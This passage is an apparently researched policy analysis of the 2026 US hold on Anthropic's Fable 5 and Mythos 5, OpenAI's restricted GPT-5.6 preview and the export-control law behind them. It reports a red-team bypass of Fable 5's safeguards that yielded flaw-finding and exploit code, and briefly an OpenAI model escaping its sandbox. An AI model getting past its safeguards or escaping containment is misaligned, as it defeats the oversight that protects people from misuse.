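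On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that night or the next morning. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. The Irish Times reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about frontier models in general.

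Officials tried for hours on Friday to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's opening position was that the finding was "not a real issue", while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. A letter from Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

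Lutnick's "is-informed" letter, quoted by News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign destination or any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement covered a bank in Paris, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The directive did not order it to cut off Americans, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result and knew the company could not comply any other way. Officials had asked for a complete withdrawal that morning and turned to export law only after Anthropic declined, which supports that reading. City AM's *Trump to reject UK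 plea over Anthropic ban* also describes a reported plan to have the models withdrawn entirely while officials assessed them.

The letter therefore imposed a one-off compulsory hold on access for the whole public, although its wording covered only foreigners. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* calls this the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. The hold was more disruptive than a delayed launch because it removed a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

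### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. It later tested other models on the tasks from Amazon's report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could write the single demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had worked only on probably harmless requests that Fable 5 refused as a precaution.

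An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic focused on how little the bypass had released, while the official was thinking about the model behind the safeguards, which Anthropic itself had described as the most capable hacking model in the world. Even though it released little, the bypass showed that the safeguards could fail. Anthropic replied that it had other layers of defence and that no tester had found a bypass that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

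If officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, no developer could have supplied them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that companies "cannot fully fix" such bypasses and that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be capable of similar things. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases.

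Many security specialists took Anthropic's side. On 14 June, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent Lutnick and Cairncross an open letter asking them to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories that evening, and the total later approached 150. SC Media reports that the signatories included the heads of security companies, at least 26 current or former corporate security chiefs and a former NSA AI official.

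The signatories argued that the bypass had only let Fable 5 review code for security flaws, which defenders need to do faster than their adversaries. They added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so attackers would soon have similar tools whatever the US government did. They wanted any restriction to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and to go no further than public safety required.

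The letter's point about the bypass is strong. It is consistent with Anthropic's tests and the judgement of Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, although Anthropic had brought her in to assess Amazon's report. The point about China is stronger against a long hold than against one lasting a few weeks. The letter's description of Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claims for Mythos 5. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the controls, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Glasswing was exclusive.

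Moussouris also predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. She was right about the fix Anthropic chose, which blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### How the models came back

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. Officials arranged meetings for them at the Commerce Department and the CIA, and with Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. The public learned little about what the government itself had found. On 18 June, House members wrote to Commerce asking for the factual basis of the earlier letter and the technical evaluation behind it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none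 was required (S&P Global, 2026).

The government first eased its restrictions on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 organisations, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic said these organisations "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in a statement quoted in Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Reddie (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards,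 stayed offline.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government, so the government still influenced who got the model after the legal order ended.

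*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms Lutnick set out. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic described its promises in more detail. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff available during testing. It will notify officials quickly when it discovers a significant bypass of the safeguards and share its threat reports with them before publication. It also promised research teams, a "significant compute allocation" for government testing, and help developing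 a voluntary industry standard. The compute offer addressed one of the White House's reported objections in April to wider Mythos access.

Two of these promises resemble a duty to report and early access, which are milder forms of government involvement. No statute or published rule required Anthropic to make them, but it did so under the threat of another letter.

The technical change was much smaller. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had caused the alarm, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders can't check this against a CAISI report, because officials had reportedly told the centre in early June to stop publishing its model evaluations.

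Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating bypasses. The draft measures how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure if a small older model could do the same. With an agreed scale, officials might have asked for a correction on 12 June and left the model on sale.

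### OpenAI's limited preview

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. It had been demonstrating the model to the government for about a month. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

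OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the company had expected to release the model in stages, but not to need the government's approval for each customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback.

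OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, named after the strongest of the three versions. The company wrote that the process "keeps the best tools" from people who need them, including cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default. It agreed because it considered this the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. On one exploit-writing test, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the highest danger level in its own safety rules.

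CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*), and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. A White House official disputed the word "approved", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

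The official's statement is legally consistent with a requested hold, but it left out what had just happened to a company that did refuse. A person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after it. But Axios' source on GPT-5.6 said OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of receiving a letter only partly explains OpenAI's cooperation.

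| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of government involvement | One-off compulsory hold, after Anthropic declined a request | Requested hold |
| When it began | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| Outside access during the hold | None at first; Mythos 5 for more than 100 US organisations from 26 June | About 20 approved companies at the start |
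| Use inside the company | Closed to foreign employees at first | No reported limit |
| Largest possible share of a 180-day lead over China | 10% | 7% |

The last row is the worst case, in which all work on the next model stopped. Anthropic probably lost more time per day of its hold than OpenAI did, because many of its staff are foreign nationals and the letter cut them off from the company's best models. Even so, neither hold could have reduced the American lead by much.

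The commercial damage is harder to measure. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own. In a competition to build the largest AI ecosystem, that reaction may have done more damage than the 18 days did.

### What officials were waiting for

The best evidence that release depended on cyber readiness comes from Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. When the controls began, an administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus, which might happen in the next few weeks. Axios later reported that any model at Mythos level or above would face the same condition. This was readiness in a narrow sense, since the official spoke of the government's own security systems and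 not of hospitals or water companies. But the plan was still to keep a finished model from the public until an organisation other than its developer had improved its defences.

Some later events fit this explanation. The hold fell within the 30 days that the June order gave agencies to prioritise national security networks. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back run and protect critical infrastructure, and the public got Fable 5 after them. GPT-5.6, the next model at a similar level, also faced a hold.

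The way the Anthropic hold ended fits less well with the idea that its purpose was to get systems patched. Neither the reported terms of the release nor the quoted parts of Lutnick's letters mention the state of the government's systems. The only known changes between 12 and 30 June were at Anthropic, which trained a classifier and made promises. Agencies may have repaired classified networks without telling anyone, but 18 days is very little time for such work, and defenders had Mythos 5 back for only four days before the controls ended. The hold also began by taking the newest model away from defenders, which was a strange first step if the goal was patching, although Anthropic's older models stayed available.

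Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter gave yet another reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The earlier dispute over the telecom company makes this worry believable. But Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries, and a ban that covers British banks and Canadian engineers goes far beyond the stated danger. Export rules require a reason of this type, so the wording may reflect the legal tool Lutnick chose more than his reason for wanting the models offline.

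Better safeguards explain more of what happened. The alarm began with a bypass, and a US official told the Financial Times that fixing it could end the standoff. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The controls ended after Anthropic made a fix and CAISI tested it. In the OpenAI case, the source who said officials had intervened because of GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" ability also said the officials wanted to be sure that companies had adequate protections in place.

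Officials may also have been punishing a company they disliked. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, used the episode to repeat that his department had been right to throw Anthropic "out of our building". Another official said "They screwed us" and complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the June executive order. That complaint is odd because the order's review was voluntary and agencies had not yet designed it. The administration also left OpenAI's existing models alone, despite their comparable abilities, and one source told Axios that the solution might simply be for Anthropic to change its attitude.

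Old grievances probably made the response harsher, but they don't explain why it happened. The White House had recently been repairing relations with Anthropic, and a White House official called the Pentagon dispute completely unrelated. Agencies kept using Anthropic's models. Officials asked for a pause before they imposed one, and within two weeks they asked a company on much better terms with the administration to restrict a similar model. Anthropic's refusal seems to have angered officials most on 12 June.

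The two holds are strong evidence that this administration will keep a capable model from the public for security reasons, and will compel a company that refuses. A White House official told Axios that innovation was the "number one priority" but that "our hands were tied", which comes close to directly contradicting the fourth premise. The holds are weaker evidence that the administration will hold a model until defences are ready. At least one anonymous official described that policy, but the government ended the Anthropic hold on terms that a single company could meet.

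### Whether later models faced the same condition

In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported, citing CNBC, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners in their restricted programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Approving partners does not by itself determine when a model is released to the public. Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan and later criticised the administration, had already said in June that the country had an "informal" licensing regime for AI, without consistent rules.

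Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, although the institute had tested its earlier models and helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. British officials feared that American laboratories were becoming protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

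An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic appears to have complied, while OpenAI declined to comment.

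This delayed early access for a foreign government's testers but left the date of general release to the companies, so it was not a release hold. Still, the administration gave cyber readiness as its reason, three months after the Anthropic case. That reason is less convincing here than for a public launch, because a government institute that tests models for dangerous abilities is an unlikely attacker, and its findings could help American defenders too. The main danger would be a leak or theft from the institute.

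The senior official who explained the request first gave a different reason, "Because they're American companies", and then said that making the request was the policy "with every new frontier model". But Britain's government said that the institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or companies did not always follow it.

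On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give British testers early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work and does not attribute any of it to American systems being better defended.

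## What legal power the government has to hold back a model

The June letter covered only foreign people and organisations, but it led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. The laws Commerce cited don't let it stop an American company from selling a finished model to Americans. Without a new statute, the president can ask a company to wait, refuse to buy its products, demand information from it and restrict its exports. Of these, only export restrictions have forced a company to hold back a model, and lawyers dispute whether they apply to models used over the internet.

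### How the export-control route works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports of goods, software and technology, mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to export them, as GAO, Congress's auditor, explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. It can change these rules without first asking for public comment, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

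Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Suppose Corvid Labs employs an Indian engineer in Seattle on a work visa. If the weights of its model Magpie need a licence for India, Corvid must get one before she can open them. The rule would not apply if she were a permanent US resident.

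BIS can add an item to the list by publishing a rule, or it can send one company an is-informed letter. It sent such letters to the chip company Nvidia in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that these letters often come before broader public restrictions.

The June letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries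 such as China and Russia.

Each legal ground has its own procedure. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later said that Commerce's own letter required no interagency review. That position is reasonable under the regulation, but it doesn't explain how Commerce could also rely on section 4817 without following its process.

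### Whether using a model is an export

The government's case for controlling access needs four premises.

1. A frontier model is technology that the export rules cover.
2. Letting people use the model over the internet releases that technology to them.
3. Releasing technology to a foreign person is an export.
4. Commerce may require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country.

Lawyers broadly accept that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner is an export. They disagree about the rest.

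The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The plans for a missile part clearly qualify. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce never identified the items for which Anthropic's models were necessary. The regulations do list "models" as a form of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and can't have been written with AI models in mind.

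The biggest dispute is over what counts as a release. When someone in Toronto asks Magpie a question, the answer goes to Canada but the weights stay on Corvid's servers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because potential access reveals nothing.

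Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates that Commerce would point to distillation, in which a foreign developer trains its own model on Magpie's answers. The essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. This is sometimes possible, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison only partly helps Anthropic, because reverse-engineering a program is slow, whereas American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. But distillation produces a different model with some of the same abilities, and most customers aren't attempting it.

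Another exception in the regulations covers software that is already widely disseminated, which complicates Commerce's case for controlling Fable 5. There was a release to control only if using the model amounts to receiving it, but in that case Anthropic had arguably been disseminating it to the public for three days before the letter arrived. This argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because only a few partners ever had it.

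The last premise is about how far the letter reached beyond the military-intelligence users that the regulation covers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gives the stated risk a factual basis, but calls the worldwide requirement "without precedent". The best defence of the requirement is that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell a Canadian student from a Russian intelligence officer. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) presents the government's position as stopping the export first and settling the technical arguments later. That position justifies a short emergency measure better than a long one.

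Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter, before its text was public. The Harvard essay, which discusses the published text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The premise about release looks the weakest, because Commerce would have to explain away its own published guidance.

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Anthropic negotiated instead, and a week later Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, which left little for a court to set aside. A hold that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

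### Weights, outputs or any access

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control, and controlling each would affect Magpie's launch very differently.

| Target | Whom a control would stop | Main legal difficulty | Effect on Magpie's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign staff who handle the weights, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Small, since the weights are the technology itself | Little, because customers never receive the weights |
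| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who would receive material such as exploit code | Commerce must say which controlled items the outputs help people make or use | Corvid could launch if its filters worked |
| Any access | Every foreign user | Remote use may not be an export | Corvid would have to wait, or launch only for verified Americans |

A control on weights is legally the safest option, but it could hurt security because it might bar foreign researchers from working on the model when a company needs them to fix it. It also wouldn't delay public access to the model unless the developer planned to publish the weights.

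Controlling a model's outputs avoids the argument about release, since users clearly receive the answers. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might be "technology" under the regulations. Harvard Law Review objects that the June letter named the models rather than particular answers, and that answers nobody has requested yet are only potential access. A better-drafted letter could address the first objection, but it would still in effect require good filters, which a developer can provide without waiting for anyone to patch vulnerabilities.

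Only a control on all access resembles the June hold, which blocked Americans only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. The R Street Institute notes that people typically register for AI services with little more than an email address and can disguise their location. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship information. If Corvid can verify nationality, it could receive the same letter and still sell Magpie throughout the United States. Export controls may therefore become less useful for holding back a domestic release as companies get better at complying with them.

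Just Security suggests that Commerce may be limited to private, one-off directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety regulation. Existing law may allow more. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, in which BIS could publish the technical features that make a model a concern. That would give every developer the same rule without a vote in Congress. But it would still be an export rule, so it would not cover sales to Americans and would depend on the same disputed idea of release.

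The threat of a letter can be effective even if its legal basis is doubtful, because a company two weeks from a launch might well accept a short delay to avoid a long lawsuit. S&P Global reports that when Kessler was asked how the government could make the next developer join the voluntary review, he said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

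### The 2025 rule on model weights

In its last days, the Biden administration put model weights on the control list through the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. Its model controls covered only certain closed-weight models, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded the rule "immediately" on returning to office, while the Harvard essay dates the rescission to May 2025. The official record shows that the process took much longer.

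| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The rule took effect |
| 15 January 2025 | The Federal Register published it |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it |
| 15 May 2025 | Companies would have had to start complying with most of it |
| 12 May 2026 | GAO found that the rule remained legally in effect |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS formally rescinded it |

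The rule was in the regulations for just over 22 months, and Commerce never enforced it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, his department already had a published control on model weights but had told its staff to ignore it. Enforcing it would have been embarrassing. It also wouldn't have achieved what officials wanted, because Fable 5's users never received the weights.

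The November rule removed 4E091, the list entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. If Commerce wants to control weights again, it will have to write a new entry or impose the controls by letter.

The same rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), limits how much American computing power Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. It requires a licence for the chips, which physically cross a border, so BIS doesn't need to call remote use an export. The rule sets a numerical threshold and gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, so BIS can evidently write a detailed public standard when it wants to. But BIS couldn't use the same method for a model running on servers in Virginia, because there is no shipment to license.

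### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives voted to fill this gap on 12 January 2026, five months before the Anthropic letter, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). According to Rozenshtein, the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online.

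The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can regulate under the 2018 Act. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item's. The use counts only if the Commerce Secretary determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about planned rules but wouldn't need their approval.

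Mayer Brown treats the bill as suggesting that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would have little need to grant a power the agency already had. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and courts give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed.

In the Senate, the bill went to the Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from December 2025. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* indicates that the House bill was still in committee in August 2026. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

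The lopsided House vote shows that many members who want to beat China also support more control over American technology. But the bill concerns foreigners, so even if it became law, Corvid could sell Magpie to every American on the day it finished training. The bill would give a letter like Lutnick's a firmer legal basis, but it would not create a standing mandatory hold.

### Other powers the president could try

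Biden's 2023 order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, which also lets the president allocate resources for national defence and put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. A president could try to use the Act to claim much of Corvid's computing power for government testing, which might delay Magpie's launch. But that would not forbid the release, and Corvid could argue in court that the Act was never meant for this purpose.

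The government might also use sanctions law to hold back a model. Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Act, too, mainly covers dealings with foreigners.

The government can use procurement to influence companies that want its business. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A California court struck down one designation in August 2026, along with an order that defence contractors stop doing business with the company. In September an appeals court upheld the other, so the Pentagon can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. The government may therefore refuse to buy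 a model, but its attempt to cut the developer off from other customers failed.

The money is also small for a leading developer. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, less than half a per cent of the $47 billion annual revenue rate the company reported in May 2026. A smaller company that depends on government contracts would find the pressure much harder to resist.

### What a statute would have to add

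None of these powers amounts to a standing mandatory hold for cyber readiness. Congress would have to supply at least five things.

| Missing element | Position in June 2026 | What a statute would have to say |
|---|---|---|
| Power over domestic release | Commerce claimed power over foreign access only | Nobody may release a covered model to the public, American or foreign, during a hold |
| Published threshold | The letter named two models and set no test | Which test applies, what score triggers a hold and who runs the test |
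| Readiness test | An official wanted government systems "hardened enough" but gave no measure | Which systems need which defences, and who certifies them |
| Time limit | The controls lasted until Lutnick withdrew them | When the hold ends unless an agency justifies an extension |
| Appeal | Anthropic could negotiate or sue | Who reviews a hold, and how quickly |

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to set the threshold for restricting a model. A government can restrict a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do, or whenever it has a dangerous ability. If GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws as Magpie, the first approach allows Magpie to be sold and the second may not. The first does less commercial harm, but it requires testers to know what every rival model can do, including Chinese ones. The second is easier to administer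 and would restrict many more models. Either approach would require developers to hand over their models for testing, which they now do voluntarily.

An appeal would need to be fast, because a company that wins after six months has already lost most of a new model's value. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so a company mainly has to argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. A hold on domestic release would probably also face a free-speech challenge. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, has asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

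The readiness test would be the hardest part to write. No federal agency can make every hospital and water company install its patches, so a hold that lasted until all of them were safe might never end. Congress could instead name a short list of systems, such as the main operating systems, browsers and banking software, and require Magpie to be held until their makers had patched the serious flaws Magpie found. A limit of 60 days, with one possible extension, would let Corvid plan its launch even if some patches were late. The law would also have to let defenders use Magpie during the hold.

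## Who has supported and opposed mandatory holds

A standing mandatory hold on releases to Americans would need an act of Congress, which the president could veto. The fourth premise covers only officials, not members of Congress, the companies that lobby them or the voters who elect them. In 2025 few of them were asking for such a law. By December 2026 the head of a leading AI company had asked Congress to let the government block models. Democrats had also won both chambers, and their House leader had promised to make AI rules a priority. But most of the proposals would make a company wait until its own model was safer, not until hospitals and power companies were better defended.

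### How the companies' positions moved

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman of OpenAI how much a system of prior government approval would harm America's chances in the AI race. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had told another Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models.

Anthropic was friendlier to regulation and wanted stronger rules, but it asked for measures weaker than licensing. In June, Amodei (2026) explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effects on jobs. These measures had "felt like all that was possible", because AI still looked like an ordinary technology and most policymakers saw no reason to intervene.

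Pressure for a slowdown grew over the summer of 2026, much of it from inside the industry. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of development, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Altman then discussed with his staff a voluntary safety pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the rivals might be hard to persuade.

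On 12 September, Amodei argued publicly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

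Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also backed the call. Musk's support was a surprise because in May he was among the executives with reservations about even a voluntary government review. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, did not join them and dismissed the risks as overblown.

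The executives asked for pacing, the slower research that Parrack defends, not a release hold. Suppose Corvid Labs took twice as long to train its next model, Magpie, but put it on sale the day it was finished. Corvid would have done what Amodei asked, but hospitals would have had no extra time to install patches before attackers could use Magpie. Someone worried about unpatched hospitals therefore has more reason to want a hold than someone worried about losing control of AI, who has more reason to want slower training.

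The executives also had commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't mean the rules would be bad.

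### Delays the companies chose for themselves

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic revised its responsible scaling policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a promise to pause development under certain conditions (Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*). The company slowed down anyway in the autumn, and on 30 November Amodei (2026) described several voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The six-week delay that Johnson linked to a release applies to pretraining, the first stage of training a model, according to the Associated Press and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The pause in general releases is a separate decision with no announced end date.

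| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | What it was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection of the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend |
| General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic is satisfied | Better classifiers to detect misuse |
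| Full internal use of one frontier model | Until Anthropic had done more testing | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on improving later ones | 14 days after training | Nothing specific; Amodei called the wait an experiment |

None of these four delays is a release hold. Only the pause in general releases affects when the public gets a finished model, and none of the delays depends on whether anyone else has installed patches. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic did find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems.

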